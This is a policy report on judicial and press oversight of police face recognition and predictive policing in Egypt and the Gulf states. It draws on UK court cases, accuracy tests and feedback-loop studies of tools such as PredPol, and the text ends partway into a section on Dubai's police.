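# Oversight of AI policing tools in states with weak judicial review

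## What oversight of police technology is, and which states lack it

Oversight of police technology means that institutions outside a police force find out which tools the force uses and make it change its practices if it uses them unlawfully. Two kinds of software have made this harder over the past decade. Face recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces and scores how alike they are. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Both process data about large numbers of people whom the police do not suspect of anything, and many of those people cannot complain because they never learn of it. In Egypt and the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman), police use such tools, courts seldom rule against the security services, and reporters cannot investigate them freely.

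Judicial review is the power of a court to examine an act of the state and annul it if it is unlawful. The court decides whether the police acted within their legal powers and leaves the policy choice to Parliament and the police. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) ruled on the use of live face recognition in London, which searches faces as people pass a camera. They stressed that they were not deciding whether the technology was a good idea.

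An independent regulator is a public body that supervises a field, such as the handling of personal data, without taking instructions from ministers or the police. A press is free if reporters can investigate the police and publish what they find without risking prison or the closure of their outlets.

Courts can compel more from the police than other oversight bodies can. A force defending a claim has to disclose its rules and figures and justify them in law. If it loses, judges can annul the policy, forbid the practice or declare it unlawful, and sometimes order compensation. A regulator can do only what its statute allows. When the first British case on live face recognition reached the courts, two commissioners oversaw police cameras. The Information Commissioner could enforce data protection law, but the Surveillance Camera Commissioner could only encourage, review and advise.

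The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview AI, a US company that sells face searches to police, in 2022 and ordered it to delete data. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company was still contesting the fine in October 2026, arguing that its software does not monitor behaviour and that deletion could end its business. So even a regulator that can issue fines and deletion orders can wait years for them to take effect, and this case was against a supplier, not a police force.

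The press cannot compel a police force to do anything, but it can publish what the force has left out, which a claimant or member of parliament can then ask about.

### Two British cases

South Wales Police used live face recognition about fifty times between May 2017 and April 2019. Software compared the faces of people passing cameras on vans or poles with a watchlist, the set of stored faces the system searches for. Each watchlist covered 400 to 800 people. The system may have scanned around half a million faces in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was not on a watchlist but passed near the cameras twice, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He sued with support from the civil liberties organisation Liberty, and in 2019 he lost on every ground.

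In August 2020 three Court of Appeal judges reversed much of that result in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Their main concern was how much freedom the rules left to individual officers. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". In practice, published rules must let people foresee roughly what the police may do and keep officers from acting arbitrarily.

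The judges found two gaps. The rules did not make clear who could be put on a watchlist. Besides suspects and people wanted on warrants, one police document listed "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone of interest to the police. Also, no document specified where the police could use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment mentioned only that the force had tried the system at all types of event, and the judges pointed out that this described its practice but set no limits on it.

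Bridges won on two more grounds. Data protection law required the force to assess the system's impact, but its assessment wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8 at all. The force also breached the equality duty, which requires public bodies to think in advance about how a policy may affect different groups, because it never checked whether the software worked less well on women or ethnic minorities. The vendor, a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC, kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that the force could not hand its own duty to a supplier. They also held that having an officer check each alert was not enough to meet the duty, since people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that this software was biased.

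By the force's own count, which became public in the process, 208 of 290 alerts in about a year to June 2018 pointed to the wrong person.

Edward Bridges lost on proportionality, which many people would consider the main argument. The judges held that the two deployments were proportionate because the effect on a passer-by whose data the system deletes almost at once is negligible, and a negligible effect does not become more serious when many people experience it. They left open whether the same reasoning would apply in a challenge to a whole policy. The remedy was also modest. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the judges granted a declaration, which states that conduct was unlawful without ordering anyone to do anything, and the force did not appeal. A declaration works only where the police expect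 to obey courts. British police evidently do, since the London policy of 2024 has one section on who may go on a watchlist and another on where the cameras may go.

The second dispute led to that policy. On 23 February 2024 a system run by London's Metropolitan Police matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on its watchlist because he was wanted for breach of bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. In May he and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, filed for judicial review. By September the police had replaced their earlier policy, and in December they agreed to pay Thompson a settlement.

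The police decided on a review on 14 March, ten weeks before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit may at most have sharpened the review that led to the new rules. The claimants then challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026.

Under the policy, officers may use live face recognition in three situations:

- at "hotspots" for crime or missing persons
- to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat
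- where specific intelligence places a person they seek at a location

A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district. To find hotspots, police analysts lay a fixed grid of hexagons over London and score each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. A hotspot watchlist may include people suspected of offences typical of the area, people suspected of serious crime anywhere, people wanted by the courts and some offenders under court orders. Police must delete the watchlist within 24 hours. A senior officer has to authorise each deployment and must refuse if it would be disproportionate.

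The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found that these rules together were enough to rule out arbitrary decisions. The claimants argued that the police could still choose virtually any busy area of London, and offered a mathematician's analysis to support this. The judges refused to admit it. In the summary accompanying the ruling, the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they explained that the analysis dealt with the reach and effectiveness of the cameras and did not help to settle whether the policy was lawful.

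*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that the High Court claim against the Metropolitan Police was framed so narrowly that it left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they barely argued that it was discriminatory. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because they would not speculate about future uses. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow. Two months later, *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the police planned to mount fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Their six-month pilot in Croydon had scanned over 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests.

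The case stopped nothing, but it left a detailed public record. Anyone can now read the rules for watchlists and locations and see that the police counted twelve false alerts between January and early October 2025. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, analysed the police data for the policy's first eight months and found that the cameras had processed 1,707,194 people in 130 deployments. The watchlists averaged 15,537 names, at least nineteen times the size of those in South Wales. Critics who think the judges were wrong about proportionality now have the figures they would need to argue the point in a future case.

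### Which states lack these checks

The most direct measure of how far courts restrain a government is the Rule of Law Index, published by the World Justice Project (2025), a US non-profit. The 2025 edition drew on the experiences of more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars in 143 countries. In the 2026 edition, Egypt scored 0.35 on a scale from zero to one and ranked 135th of 143, according to Saher's *Egypt ranks last worldwide on government openness in rule-of-law index* (2026). It ranked last of the ten countries in its region, and last in the world on open government. Britain also slipped in that edition, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026), so it is a useful contrast but not a fixed standard.

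Egypt does worst where a judge or a newspaper would have to restrain the executive, which its overall rank does not show. In the World Justice Project's 2024 edition, the latest with a full breakdown available for this report, Egypt came 140th of 142 on both constraints on government powers and fundamental rights, which include free expression. It ranked less badly on criminal justice (109th) and on order and security (102nd).

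Other scorecards give more favorable ratings. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency that rates countries before funding them, put Egypt at the 52nd percentile on rule of law and the 4th on civil liberties, using data up to 2023. A broad rule-of-law score counts things like contract enforcement, which a state can do well even if its courts are afraid to rule against the interior ministry. The civil liberties figure is therefore the better guide for police technology.

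Legal reform in Egypt has been mixed at best. Rights groups objected that a new Criminal Procedure Code would limit defendants' rights and widen prosecutors' powers. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that tracks democratic institutions, President al-Sisi took the rare step of sending the bill back to parliament after many appeals. He ratified a revised version in November 2025, to take effect in October 2026.

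The Gulf monarchies are harder to score because the World Justice Project's index covers only two of the six, the UAE and Kuwait, so much of the comparison rests on each state's institutions. In all six, a hereditary ruler appoints the government and the senior judges. Saudi Arabia has no elected legislature. The UAE's Federal National Council is advisory, and the rulers choose half its members. Qatar held its only election for a national legislative council in 2021 and ended such elections by referendum in 2024. Oman elects a lower chamber with narrow powers. Bahrain elects one too, but has dissolved the main opposition groups. The press differs less across the six than the institutions do. Qatar funds Al Jazeera, which reports aggressively on other governments and much less on Qatar's.

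Kuwait used to be the exception because its elected National Assembly could publicly question ministers, including the interior minister, and vote them out of office. It used these powers often enough that governments feared it. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Since then, no elected body in Kuwait has been able to make ministers answer questions about police technology, such as camera contracts.

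Kuwait's courts remain, but their membership is changing. In July 2026 the justice minister announced that Kuwaitis made up 87 per cent of the judiciary and that full nationalisation was due by 2030 (Arab Times, *Expat Judicial Positions Near End as Kuwaitization of Judiciary Reaches 87%*, 2026). This could make the courts more or less independent. Foreign judges on renewable contracts have an obvious reason not to annoy the government, but the state is choosing their replacements while there is no parliament to object.

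### Where the facts about deployments come from

In the London case, the two sides challenged each other's evidence. The judges set aside most of Carlo's evidence because she wrote as an advocate, and accepted the main police figures because nobody contested them. In the South Wales case, the police could not rely on the vendor's assurances about its training data because no outsider could check them. Evidence is rarely tested this way in Egypt and the Gulf, and most of what outsiders know about a system there comes from someone with a stake in it.

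Interior ministries announce systems to reassure the public or to deter people. Their announcements are fair evidence that they bought a system but poor evidence that it works. Vendors describe what a product can do, which may include features the customer never switched on. Exiles and former detainees know what happened to them, but seldom know which software, if any, led the police to them. Campaign groups gather that testimony and naturally pick the cases that support their argument.

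For these countries, the wording of this report shows where each claim comes from. "The ministry announced" marks an official claim, "the company advertises" a vendor's claim, and "told researchers" an account from an exile or a detainee. Where a claim rests on a campaign group, the report names the group. The evidence is strongest when people who have no reason to help each other agree. If a ministry boasts of a camera network and a dissident complains about the same one, the network almost certainly exists, though neither can say how often it misidentifies people.

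## How a face recognition system turns a camera image into a police stop

How often a face recognition system misidentifies people depends largely on choices that police forces, ministries and vendors make before it scans anyone. The software compares faces, but people decide whose faces it looks for, how alike two faces must be to trigger an alert, and what happens to the person it flags.

### From photograph to stop

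The process starts with enrolment, when an official loads a photograph into the system with a name and, if the rules require one, a reason. The state usually has the photograph already, from an identity card, a visa application or an arrest. According to Interpol's *تحديد سمات الوجه* (2025), an Arabic factsheet on the face recognition system it runs for its members, passport-style pictures work best because they have even lighting and a neutral background. A poor picture can make results less accurate or rule out a search. Ageing, cosmetic surgery and drug use can change a face after enrolment.

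The software has to find the faces in each camera frame and bring them to a standard position. Patrick Grother, who works on the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "capture envelope" in *Face Recognition* (2026) for the range of poses, lighting, sharpness and image sizes within which the software works. Outside that range, the software misses people and can also match strangers. For example, the faces of two different people at 32 by 24 pixels, a size common in ordinary video, can score as very alike.

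A neural network then converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers. The vendor has trained the network on many photographs so that pictures of the same person give more similar lists than pictures of different people. Interpol notes that its system does not directly measure the distances between facial features. An officer therefore cannot tell from the embeddings why two faces matched.

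The software compares the new embedding with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. Each vendor has its own scale. Grother gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the French vendor Idemia scored the pair at 6,803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pictures at all.

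The owner of the system sets the threshold. Algorithms score on different scales, so an outsider cannot interpret a threshold such as 0.6 without knowing the algorithm, its version and how it performed in tests at that setting.

Live systems raise an alert only when a score passes the threshold. Retrospective searches often have no threshold and return a fixed number of the closest candidates, however weak the matches. If the person in the picture is not in the database, the officer still gets a list, and everyone on it is the wrong person. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that situation at 100 per cent, so avoiding a false match depends on whoever reads the list.

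At Interpol, trained examiners compare the pictures and classify a candidate as possible, excluded or inconclusive. In British retrospective searches, a trained operator confirms a match and an investigating officer then reviews it with the other evidence (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). In live use, an operator or officer has far less time to check a match.

People are not good at comparing the faces of strangers. By Grother's account, software is far better at it, especially when the human is tired, hurried or untrained. Humans are still better with people they know well, with twins and siblings, and at spotting a small feature that rules out a match. Even an obvious mismatch can get through. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking after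 a bad match, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the surveillance footage was not.

Finally, an officer decides whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police say that officers may ask for identification and check court orders, and that an alert does not automatically lead to an arrest.

| Step | Who decides | Record it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The police unit or ministry that compiles the watchlist | Name, photograph, reason for the entry, officer responsible |
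| Detection | The vendor, and whoever places the cameras | Footage and a count of faces |
| Embedding | The vendor, through its network and training photographs | Software version |
| Comparison | Nobody; the software computes a score | Scores, if the system keeps them |
| Threshold | The police force or ministry, or the vendor by default | Log of settings and changes |
| Alert | Nobody; it follows from the threshold | Both images, score, time and place |
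| Human check | An operator in a van or command centre, the control room for cameras and alerts | The operator's verdict |
| Stop | The officer on the street | A stop form, an arrest record or nothing |

Every record in the last column is optional unless a law or an internal rule requires it.

### Why a longer watchlist produces more false alerts

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. It is usually tiny, but each passer-by goes through one comparison for every face on the watchlist. If the false match rate is *p* and the watchlist has *N* faces, a stranger gets through without any false match with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. As long as *N* × *p* is well below one, this is very close to *N* × *p*, which gives a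 simple rule:

**expected false alerts ≈ faces scanned × watchlist size × false match rate**

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. One honest visitor in 2,000 would set off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce five false alerts.

Suppose a city camera network scans 100,000 faces a day against a watchlist of 10,000 people, with a false match rate of one in 10 million. It will produce about 100 false alerts a day. If 20 wanted people pass the cameras and the system finds 18 of them, officers receive 118 alerts, of which 15 per cent are correct. If the ministry then expands the watchlist to 100,000 names while the same 20 wanted people pass the cameras, false alerts rise to about 1,000 and correct ones stay at 18. Under 2 per cent of alerts are then correct, although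 the software's error rates have not changed.

A force can offset the extra false alerts from a longer watchlist by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it wants. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures this trade-off. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used footage of 401 volunteers who had each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. It ran the footage through Corsight's software against a watchlist of about 180,000 police photographs. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 cut false alerts from 21 to two and lowered the share of volunteers found from 92 to 87 per cent. A force that made its watchlist ten times longer, and raised the threshold to keep false alerts from increasing, would therefore miss roughly five more of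 every hundred wanted people. The software would probably do worse on real crowds, because the volunteers walked in bright sunshine and had instructions not to look down at their phones.

The rule does not fit every product. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that most search algorithms compare faces one pair at a time, as the rule assumes, but that a significant minority adjust their scores to keep false alerts roughly constant as the database grows. Only a test can show which type a police force has bought.

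London's figures are much better than those of the imaginary city. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among the 470,000 people scanned in the force's Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The cameras were mounted on street furniture at both ends of the high street and ran only during 24 operations with officers present, for about 100 hours in total, judging by the arrest rate. If the watchlists averaged some 15,500 names, as the force's earlier ones did, the false match rate was around one in seven billion comparisons. That is a strong result for a system with well-placed cameras and, presumably, a strict threshold. But the force did not release the threshold or the total number of alerts, and nobody knows how many wanted people walked by unnoticed.

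The British Transport Police had a similar rate of false alerts. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), they scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. How many alerts are correct depends as much on how many wanted people pass the camera as on the software.

A correct alert may identify someone who is not wanted for arrest, since London watchlists also include people under court orders whom the police only want to check. A campaigner quoted in Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* objected that most people whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest.

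### How accurate the software is, and for whom

The best algorithms now match one decent photograph with another very accurately. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that, in NIST's March 2025 update, an algorithm from the Japanese vendor NEC had an error rate of 0.07 per cent when searching 12 million police photographs. Keyless put the right person first in 99.93 per cent of searches that compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million police photographs, but ranked only eleventh in that category. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertises a top result in NIST's latest round, announced in August.

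Grother searched for his own 2004 portrait among portraits of 12 million other people. In 2023 algorithms could find it from a photograph with his head turned by 60 degrees, and by 2026 they could find it from a full profile. He says this success depends on a recent leading algorithm, an unmanipulated picture of reasonable quality, and a matching photograph that is in the database and not too old.

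Ageing reduces accuracy most for people enrolled when young. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men ten years after they had enrolled as young teenagers. Close relatives can cause false matches at any age, because identical twins and some siblings score above ordinary thresholds. In London, for example, a system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson with his brother.

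Error rates also vary with sex, age and skin colour. Some misses come from bad photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives examples such as cameras that underexpose dark skin or sit at the wrong angle for very tall or short people. False matches occur even with excellent pictures. They arise when an algorithm gives systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, possibly because the vendor's training data contained too few faces from it. Grother adds that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

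The clearest British evidence comes from the tool that police use to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database, made by the vendor Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were among roughly 180,000 stored pictures, and the right person came out on top in 3,510. They also searched for people who were not there and counted how often the software still returned someone above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8 the results were:

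| Person searched for | Searches returning a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software found only 92 per cent of the people it should have found. The racial gaps now appeared in this rate instead. The software found 98 per cent of the Asian people it should have found, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people.

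These gaps are avoidable. The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's test, the algorithm found everyone and produced no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds.

The Corsight live test is harder to interpret. At a lenient threshold of 40, with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, 10.2 per cent of passes by Black women set off a false alert, compared with 0.2 per cent for white women. At 55, a threshold police have used in the field, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference and classed the software as equitable. But the test produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people, none of them white. With so few false alerts, the test was very unlikely to detect any but an enormous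 difference.

The published tests leave a large gap for Egypt and the Gulf. One of Grother's charts gives one algorithm's false match rates for people born in 22 countries, including Iraq and Iran but not Egypt or the six Gulf monarchies. The British tests use the categories Asian, Black and white. Results for South Asian faces are relevant to the Gulf's many migrant workers, but a police force would have to run its own test to learn how its system performs on its own citizens, and so would anyone checking the force.

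The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is falsely flagged. Grother gives an example with two groups of passers-by, one of 20,000 and one of 80,000, and a watchlist with 1,000 people from each. The system falsely matches two people from the smaller group in one of every 100,000 comparisons and two people from the larger group in one of every 10 million, and it never matches people across groups. The smaller group gets 200 false alerts and the larger one gets eight. If a ministry filled its watchlist mainly with people from the smaller group, the imbalance would grow even if the software stayed the same.

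### What a national identity database changes

British police search more than 19 million photographs of people they have arrested, which leaves out most people who have never been in custody. A national identity database covers nearly every adult. Its photographs are front-facing and evenly lit, which suits the software best, and the state renews them whenever a card expires. By searching it, police can identify people they have never suspected of anything.

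A complete database also changes the error calculation. With 10 million faces and a false match rate of one in 10 million, *N* × *p* equals one, which is too large for the simple rule to hold. The full formula gives a false match for 63 per cent of people who are not in the database. That would make live alerts useless if many passers-by had no record, but in a complete database nearly everyone has one, and the right record usually outscores the wrong ones. At the 0.07 per cent error rate from NIST's test, the system would fail on about 70 of 100,000 passers-by. The rate would be higher with street footage, perhaps much higher. Officials could lower it by searching only records of the right sex, age range or district.

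Once a system can name most passers-by, it can check their names against the watchlist and discard many of the false alerts that face comparison alone would produce. It can also log where they went. As the database of known faces grows, inaccuracy, the easiest objection to measure, becomes a weaker argument against face recognition, and tracking becomes a stronger one.

### Searching video by typed description

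Police can now also search video for people without using their faces. The search uses models trained on very large numbers of captioned pictures to represent images and text as embeddings in the same space. OpenAI published an influential one, CLIP, in 2021. The video system cuts footage into pieces, often one per person or vehicle, and stores an embedding of each. When an officer types "man in a red jacket with a rucksack", the software converts the phrase into an embedding and returns the clips with the closest embeddings. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision advertises this kind of search as AcuSeek, which it launched in 2025. Some newer products pass the clips to a language model that can answer questions about them, or let an operator describe an event in words and receive an alert when it occurs.

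A typed search involves no enrolment or watchlist, so rules about who may go on a watchlist do not apply to it. An officer can search for a type of person, such as anyone carrying a placard or wearing a particular style of religious dress, and then run the faces from the results through face recognition to get names. Like a retrospective face search without a threshold, a typed search generally returns its best results even when none of them is right. NIST's face recognition tests do not cover such searches, and a phrase such as "red jacket" will always fit many innocent people. If the system keeps the typed phrases, they could help an overseer by showing in plain language what the police were looking for, which similarity scores do not show.

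### Errors that only an outsider would find

A police force's own accuracy figures leave out some mistakes, such as wrong watchlist entries. If a court has withdrawn a warrant but nobody has removed the name from the watchlist, the system matches the right face, the officer confirms the person's identity and the force counts the alert as correct. The same happens when an official has listed someone for attending a protest. Only the person stopped, or someone with access to the reasons for each entry, can see the mistake. London's practice of deleting each watchlist straight after a deployment protects the people on it but makes old entries harder to check.

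Changes to the threshold are just as hard to see from outside. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) describes an earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's algorithm, in which the software wrongly flagged four Black people at a threshold of 0.6 and 22 at 0.56. An administrator can make a change of that size in moments.

In September 2024, UK police leaders learned that the Police National Database's facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, according to the British news site DESIblitz. Forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects and won a return to the biased setting, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.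 The data protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the police and the Home Office throughout. Yet it heard of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police leaders did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The episode came to light only through a published test and reporters with access to documents, both of which are fairly easy to come by in the UK.

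False stops can be the easiest errors to leave out of the figures. In Croydon, officers quickly recognised the one false alert, let the person go and recorded the mistake. If an officer lets someone go without recording the false alert, the system appears more accurate than it is. Where police routinely ask people for identity cards, the person stopped may never learn that software was involved, and so would not know to complain about it.

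Such errors can be numerous, as they were at the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Its stores used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff acting on false matches confronted customers and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, found thousands of false matches and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by US police as of March 2026, a minimum because it omits cases that never came to light. An auditor could estimate the number of missing stops by comparing the system's alert log with the officers' stop records, but the police hold both.

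## How predictive policing works and how it goes wrong

A crime forecast is harder to check than a face recognition alert. Police can check an alert by finding out who the person is, but when they act on a forecast, they change the records they would use to judge it.

Police use forecasts about places to decide where to send patrols, and forecasts about people to decide whom to watch, question or detain.

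### Forecasts about places

The best-known place-based product was PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other US cities used. Its developers, George Mohler and colleagues, borrowed the idea from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. In their model, each recorded crime raises the expected crime rate in its area, and the increase then fades. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for a single area:

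**λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))**

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day at time t, and μ is the area's background rate. The sum has one term for every earlier crime in the area's records, and tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the effect fades.

Suppose the background rate is 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the expected rate, raising it to 0.08. This increase then halves about every seven days. The software estimates the three constants from past records and ranks areas by expected rate. The police patrol the areas at the top of the list.

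The formula does not include race. PredPol's makers said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", according to the US news site The Markup (2021). But a crime enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol therefore forecasts where police will record incidents, which can differ from where crime happens.

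### How a patrol can confirm its own forecast

Suppose thefts are equally common in two districts, but by chance the police have recorded 11 in one and 9 in the other. A commander forecasts more theft where the count is higher and sends the only patrol there. The patrol records one theft a day, while nobody records the thefts in the other district. After 30 days the records show 41 thefts against 9. The first district's share of recorded theft has risen from 55 to 82 per cent, although the amount of theft has not changed in either district. A commander who saw only the records would probably conclude that the forecast had been right.

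Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that a real algorithm can have this problem. They ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum summarised the results in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Public health and census data suggested that drug users lived all over the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to poorer, minority areas, where they would have found more drug crime and added it to the records.

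PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a fair answer about PredPol, but the company also conceded the problem for any force that does feed such offences into its software.

Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball and patrol the matching district. They then put the ball back, and if they found a crime, they add another of the same colour.

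If crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the starting numbers determine its likely range. With 11 red balls and 9 others at the start, the share would end up between about a third and three quarters in 19 cases out of 20. Further patrols would not bring it closer to the correct share of one half.

If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Let *x* be district A's share of the balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. On average, *x* moves in proportion to

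***x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*)**

When A has more crime, this is positive for every *x* between zero and one, so A's share keeps growing until the police patrol nowhere else, however small the gap in crime. If the chances are 10 and 11 per cent, the police eventually send every patrol to the second district, although a sensible split would be close to even.

This can take a very long time, though. If the rates are that close and old records never expire, the records would have to grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of the weaker district's count to the stronger one's. The process is faster when the gap is larger or the software discards old records. A simulation based on Oakland removed 1 per cent of the balls each day. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another with only 7, but estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. A fair split would have sent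 61 per cent of patrols to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

In 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's algorithm itself, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle near the true ratio.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. In the urn model, giving reported crimes the same weight as those found by patrols reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers propose discarding some of what patrols find. If police go to one of two districts 90 per cent of the time, they would drop from the data 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. This brought the simulations back to roughly the right split between districts, but it assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. It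 also requires an honest log of where patrols went, which an outside auditor would need as well.

The loop is therefore stronger for offences that police find by looking, such as drug use, breaches of residence rules or banned gatherings, than for those that victims usually report, such as car theft. Reporting also depends on trust. A migrant worker who fears deportation is unlikely to go to the police about a stolen phone, so thefts from such workers may be missing from the records.

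### What tests of real forecasts found

Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol instead of using forecasts that police had received. Tests of real forecasts are rare because vendors seldom release the data. In randomised trials published in 2015, Mohler and colleagues compared their model with police analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. The researchers had a stake in the product, but their comparison was useful because it showed how much the software added to what the police could already do.

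The Markup obtained millions of forecasts that PredPol had sent to US police and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This does not prove a feedback loop, since victims in those places may also have reported more crime. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5 per cent.

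### Rules and scores about people

Person-based systems begin by linking records. If the police, phone companies, border agency and hospitals file people under the same identity number, a computer can combine their records into one profile. The system then needs a rule for choosing which profiles officers should look at.

The simplest method is a rule of the form "if *a*, then *b*". For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, send an officer to ask why. A risk score adds or subtracts points for several features and flags anyone who passes a limit. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, who graded residents on 100-point scales. People lost points for growing a beard, for being aged 15 to 55 or simply for belonging to the Uyghurs,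 a mostly Muslim people native to the region. If each of these took off ten points, a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would have a score of 70 before anyone looked at what he had done.

More complex systems learn the weights from past cases, which can make a score harder to explain to the person being scored. Police in Chicago used an algorithm to compile a "Strategic Subject List" of people at risk of involvement in violence. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence who learned he was on the list when an officer came to his door to warn him against committing further crimes.

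Person-based systems can also reinforce their own results. An officer who investigates a flagged person creates new records about that person and their contacts. If the rules treat an earlier investigation, or a link to someone already under suspicion, as a warning sign, one flag leads to others.

### What Dubai's 68 per cent could mean

Dubai's police have advertised predictive tools since at least 2019, when they signed an agreement with the US software company SAS at a technology fair. SAS's *Dubai Police Transforms Investigative Processes and Efficiencies* promises "advanced predictive policing" but gives no method, data or measure of success.

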